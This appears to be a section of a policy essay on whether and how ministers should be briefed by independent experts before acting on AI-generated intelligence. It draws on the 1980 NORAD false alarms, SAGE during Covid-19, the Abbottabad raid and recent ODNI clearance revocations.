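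The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every country with nuclear weapons to carry out new safety reviews that take AI into account.

Commanders can also agree which findings need a second source. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A similar rule for AI-enriched intelligence might require someone to read the original reporting on a ship's cargo before anyone boards the ship. Officials made that kind of check on the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air, but a rule could have required it when planning began.

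The rule needs an exception for threats that arrive in seconds, such as a missile closing on a warship. Nobody can trace sources in that time, so people have to do the review earlier, when they test the system and decide when to switch it on.

Someone must also be available to answer questions. After the 1980 alarms, the command centres kept special voice circuits open so that staff could quickly identify false displays. A technical expert with access to the tool's test results and raw sources could be on call in a similar way. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and experts also take leave. A large command or a national crisis centre can afford that, but a small unit would have to share experts with other units.

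In two minutes, the expert could tell a commander which part of the report came from AI, whether anyone has seen the original source and how the tool performs in such conditions. If the expert doesn't know, they should say so. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it. For the same reason, the person checking an AI finding should not be the one running the operation.

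While the checks run, a commander can take steps that are easy to reverse. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command crews started their engines so they could escape if the attack was real, then switched them off. A navy could follow a suspect ship without boarding it, and an air force could move aircraft closer to a target without authorizing them to fire.

Reversible steps are also risky, because the other side may see them without knowing the reason. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An unnamed defence official could not assure them that this would not happen, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

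## Should briefings be mandatory, and would leaders use them?

Most strategic decisions leave more time than a missile warning does, so a minister could usually spare ten minutes for an expert. People disagree about whether these briefings should be mandatory. Hughes and colleagues made their proposed briefings optional because senior decision-makers have many other demands on their time.

There are two further arguments for leaving the choice to the minister. First, analysts are already responsible for their judgements. If they have weighed a model's error rates properly, their confidence rating reflects that doubt, and a minister who then hears about it from an expert may count it twice. Second, a compulsory session would single out AI. Officials in the 2024 exercise questioned AI findings harder than other sources. Ten minutes on the faults of an image model could push a minister towards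 a less reliable human informant who comes with no warning, and human informants supplied some of Britain's worst intelligence on Iraq.

The main argument for making briefings mandatory is that, as the exercise suggested, the people who most need one may not ask for it. A requirement also creates a record, so an inquiry into a failed operation could see what the minister had heard. If briefings are optional, the inquiry may be unable to tell whether a minister who missed one was overconfident or didn't know it was available.

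### Ministers and scientists during Covid-19

The UK's response to Covid-19 is a useful precedent because scientists repeatedly briefed ministers on technical evidence before urgent decisions. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Its chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, took its conclusions to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The official inquiry's report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), found that ministers and non-expert officials often struggled to understand or question this advice.

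In May 2020, for example, Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson was confused about the types of Covid test: "he holds it in his head for a session and then it goes". In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". A minister reading AI-enriched intelligence needs to understand this distinction. In the earlier ship example, the tool's flag multiplied the odds of guilt by 95 (a relative change), but the absolute chance of guilt was still below 1%.

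The note about tests is a reason to hold the briefing immediately before the decision, since an explanation given weeks earlier may not last. But ministers kept mistaking scenarios, which show what could happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts of what would happen, even though the modellers wrote guides for them and two modellers joined the government's Covid-19 Taskforce part-time. A ten-minute briefing can correct one misreading of one finding, but it will not teach statistics. Hallett recommends a separate training module on scientific and modelling concepts for the start of an emergency.

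The evidence on whether leaders seek expertise is mixed. In Northern Ireland, ministers mostly received scientific advice through the health department. Hallett found no evidence that they had asked for the underlying papers, though the former first minister, Arlene Foster, thought the department might have been reluctant to share them. Johnson, however, arranged a meeting with dissenting scientists in September 2020. An optional briefing would probably reach only some leaders.

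### The odds before the Abbottabad raid

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. His advisers disagreed about how far to trust the evidence. Leaders who rely on AI-generated intelligence may face a similar problem, although this case did not involve AI.

The CIA team leader put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%, according to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014). Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, gave one of the lower figures, about 40%, according to reporting quoted in emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin Laden* (2011).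 Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader choosing between actions can always reduce such a range to one number. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one. Similarly, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the chance were 60%. If he trusts the higher estimate three times as much, the figure is 70%. On this reasoning, 50/50 looks too low, because most of the people in the room had said about 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to give more cautious estimates when the odds are unclear.

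*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama was estimating a probability, and argues that he meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. His words fit both views. In a television interview a week after the raid, excerpted by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation" but added that "we could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". The raid's success doesn't show which adviser had judged best, since bin Laden's presence was compatible with every estimate from 30% to 95%.

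SAGE had the opposite fault. Its minutes gave ministers a consensus view and left out minority opinions, and only some of the minutes included how confident the scientists were. Whitty told the inquiry that they should have done this more thoroughly from the beginning. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended presenting a consensus because he thought a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view.

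A briefer could avoid both problems by giving one central estimate, then the strongest dissent and the reason for it. Hallett judged the consensus approach effective on balance, but wants future minutes to state the group's confidence and the causes of its uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also have the briefer say how far new intelligence might move the estimate. This mattered in 2011 because, as Time's *How It Went Down* explains, most ways of learning more about the compound risked alerting bin Laden. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told the White House that the agency was probably near the limit of what it could find out soon, so there was little to gain by waiting.

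Obama held several meetings on the bin Laden compound and questioned his advisers without a rule requiring him to. In Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Admiral Mike Mullen, his most senior military adviser, recalls him asking "a thousand questions". But the process left few documents. Nicholas Rasmussen, who worked on counterterrorism at the White House, says in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the meetings had no written agendas and that participants could not brief their own staff afterwards. Ten years later, he and the raid's commander, Admiral William McRaven, acknowledged that their memories might blur some details. Without a rule requiring records, the most secret decisions may therefore be the least well documented.

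### A briefing by default

A reasonable compromise is to schedule a briefing whenever a decision depends on an AI finding, and to let the leader refuse it as long as an official records the refusal and the reason. The leader will sometimes have a good reason, such as having been briefed on the same system two days earlier.

Mandatory briefings would take up much more of the experts' time than of the leaders'. If a minister made 50 decisions a year that relied on AI-generated intelligence, ten-minute briefings would take about eight hours of the minister's time and, at a day's preparation each, 50 days of the experts' time. A briefing on every AI-enriched report would be impractical, because AI now helps to sort or translate so much of the material.

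Under this compromise, an office can try to avoid a briefing by arguing that the decision doesn't depend on the AI finding, and analysts who are proud of their report may agree. Someone outside both groups should settle such disputes and later check a sample of decisions that went ahead without a briefing.

A rule requiring briefings can't make leaders listen. A note that the minister "was briefed" could give the same false assurance as a report marked "reviewed". It would be more informative to record the minister's answer to one question, such as what would have to be true for the finding to be wrong.

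The objection that mandatory briefings single out AI is harder to answer. The briefer can help by comparing the AI finding with the rest of the evidence. Governments could also apply the same rule to any decision that depends on one human source, which would treat people and software equally but require more briefers.

### Could leaders outgrow briefings?

Hughes and colleagues expected that briefings might become unnecessary, partly because AI is spreading in daily life. But everyday use is a poor guide to how well an intelligence system works. Planning holidays with a chatbot, for example, doesn't teach a minister how well an image model recognises tanks in snow.

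Even experience with the right system can mislead ministers about how reliable it is. Suppose a minister has read 20 findings from one model, all correct. The model's error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get 20 in a row right about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Ministers also seldom learn whether a finding was correct, so they may count a report as correct merely because it caused no trouble.

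Covid-19 is a partial test of whether leaders understand technical advice better once they are used to it. Vallance thought officials became better at asking scientists questions as the government's structures improved. Yet in autumn 2020, after months of seeing models, ministers used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When the scenarios did not come true, critics treated them as failed predictions and attacked the modellers.

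Governments could test whether ministers' growing trust in an AI system is justified or just habit. They would first need a record of the system's errors in real use, separated by task, conditions and version. They could then plant false findings among true ones in regular exercises. Suppose ministers at first accept 60% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones. If three years later they accept 90% of the true ones and still 20% of the false ones, they have learned when to trust the system. If they instead accept 50% of the false ones, they are probably checking less.

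A good result would justify ending briefings for that system and that task. Briefings should resume when the supplier releases a new version or the system is used in new conditions. Any review of whether leaders still need briefings should measure errors as well as leaders' comfort.

### Who should advise?

No group of advisers combines access, knowledge and independence.

| Adviser | Clearance | Knowledge of the system | Conflict of interest |
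|---|---|---|---|
| Government scientists | Some have it, and others can usually get it | Often general | They work for the government making the decision |
| Agency staff | They have it | They know how analysts used it | They may defend their agency's report |
| Outside academics | Few have it | They know the methods but rarely the secret system | Usually small, unless the agency or supplier funds them |
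| The tool's supplier | Some staff have it | They know its design and training | They want to sell the tool |

The supplier's conflict of interest is the most serious. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, companies building AI tools for analysis differ from the US government in their incentives and tolerance for risk. That is another reason not to let the tool's builders brief the minister.

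The best briefer is probably a government scientist from outside the agency that wrote the report, but the scientist must be independent in practice. During the pandemic, Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers while also holding policy responsibilities in the health department, and he admitted that he seemed to be wearing "two hats". Hallett recommended making the role independent. The British briefing proposal has a similar weakness, because the JIO would help coordinate briefings about its own assessments. To avoid this, the National Security Secretariat alone could choose the briefer.

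Governments also tend to pick people they already know. Vallance acknowledged this about SAGE, and one modeller told the inquiry that SAGE's modelling group would have given more robust advice had it relied less on two London institutions. Hallett's remedy is a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications. Open calls could also fill a list of security-cleared AI experts. Before the Abbottabad raid, secrecy was so tight that McRaven had to present his first plan to Obama before he could consult his own planners. An AI expert without clearance could not have joined that meeting.

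### Can advisers bring unwelcome news?

Experts will sometimes have to tell a leader that a finding does not support what the leader wants to do. A mandatory briefing makes this easier to say. If the rules require every briefer to list a system's known failures, doing so is routine, and the briefer does not have to volunteer an objection. But no format can protect someone who expects to lose their job for saying so.

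In the United States, this worry has grown since August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising and manipulating intelligence. She wrote that a clearance is "a privilege, not a right", as Koch (2025) reported for Fox News. The officials included James Clapper, Director of National Intelligence under Obama. Gabbard claimed he had told officials to compromise normal procedures to rush out a 2017 assessment of Russia's influence on the 2016 election.

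One of the 37, Hannah (2026), gives a different account in *Purged by Tweet*. He writes that after 41 years of intelligence work he lost his clearance without a warning, an interview or a specific allegation. He learned of it from a colleague and believes the purpose was to frighten those still serving into silence.

In June 2026, Bill Pulte, the acting director, removed about 50 career and political staff within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the removals as part of a broader effort to shrink the office. On 28 July, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and said a fifth, "near final" round of terminations was under way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

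Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that the firings and revocations teach intelligence staff that they must stay silent to keep their jobs. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* argues that the administration has pushed analysis towards politicisation without changing any related law. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) observes that both sides believe intelligence has become politicised but disagree about who is responsible.

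The removals are better documented in public evidence than their effect. Shrinking the office is a legitimate aim, and some staff may have gone for reasons unrelated to anything they wrote. Hannah describes his own case first-hand, but he infers the motive. Nobody appears to have measured whether analysts now soften their judgements. Still, people who watched colleagues lose their clearances without explanation very probably felt pressure, and even a few cautious briefers would weaken a system that depends on frank warnings.

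Choosing outsiders would not solve this. An academic does not depend on the government for a salary but needs a clearance to see the evidence, and the government can withdraw it. Requiring written reasons for any revocation and allowing an independent appeal would protect briefers better. Leaders can also help by asking for disagreement. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, was sceptical of the intelligence on Abbottabad and initially wary of a raid. Mullen considered such dissent one of the greatest strengths a decision-maker can have.

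### Who is responsible if a leader ignores the advice?

The leader is responsible for the decision. Vallance said that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". British ministers blurred this division during the pandemic by repeating that they were "following the science", which they said in some form at 15 of 30 press conferences in March and April 2020. An expert witness told the inquiry that decision-makers had used the phrase as a shield, and Hallett agreed that it obscured their accountability. A minister who says "the AI identified the target" would obscure their accountability in the same way.

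A leader can have good reason to ignore a briefer, because the briefer knows the system but the leader also has to weigh diplomacy, law and the harm of doing nothing. Obama ordered the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound despite odds he called 50/50 and against the advice of his vice president, Joe Biden. A leader's decision should be judged by whether it was reasonable given what the leader knew or could easily have found out. A leader who refuses a briefing should therefore be judged as if they had heard the warnings it would have contained.

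Advisers and agencies remain responsible for their part in a decision, as American intelligence staff already are under Directive 505. A briefer who knows that a model fails in snow and keeps quiet shares the blame for a strike based on its analysis of winter images. If the agency never tested the model in snow, the people who approved its use are at fault.

None of this will have much effect unless someone outside the government can see the records. From the end of May 2020, the UK government normally published SAGE's minutes within two weeks. It cannot publish secret intelligence, but Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and the congressional intelligence committees could read the records of briefings and refusals in private.
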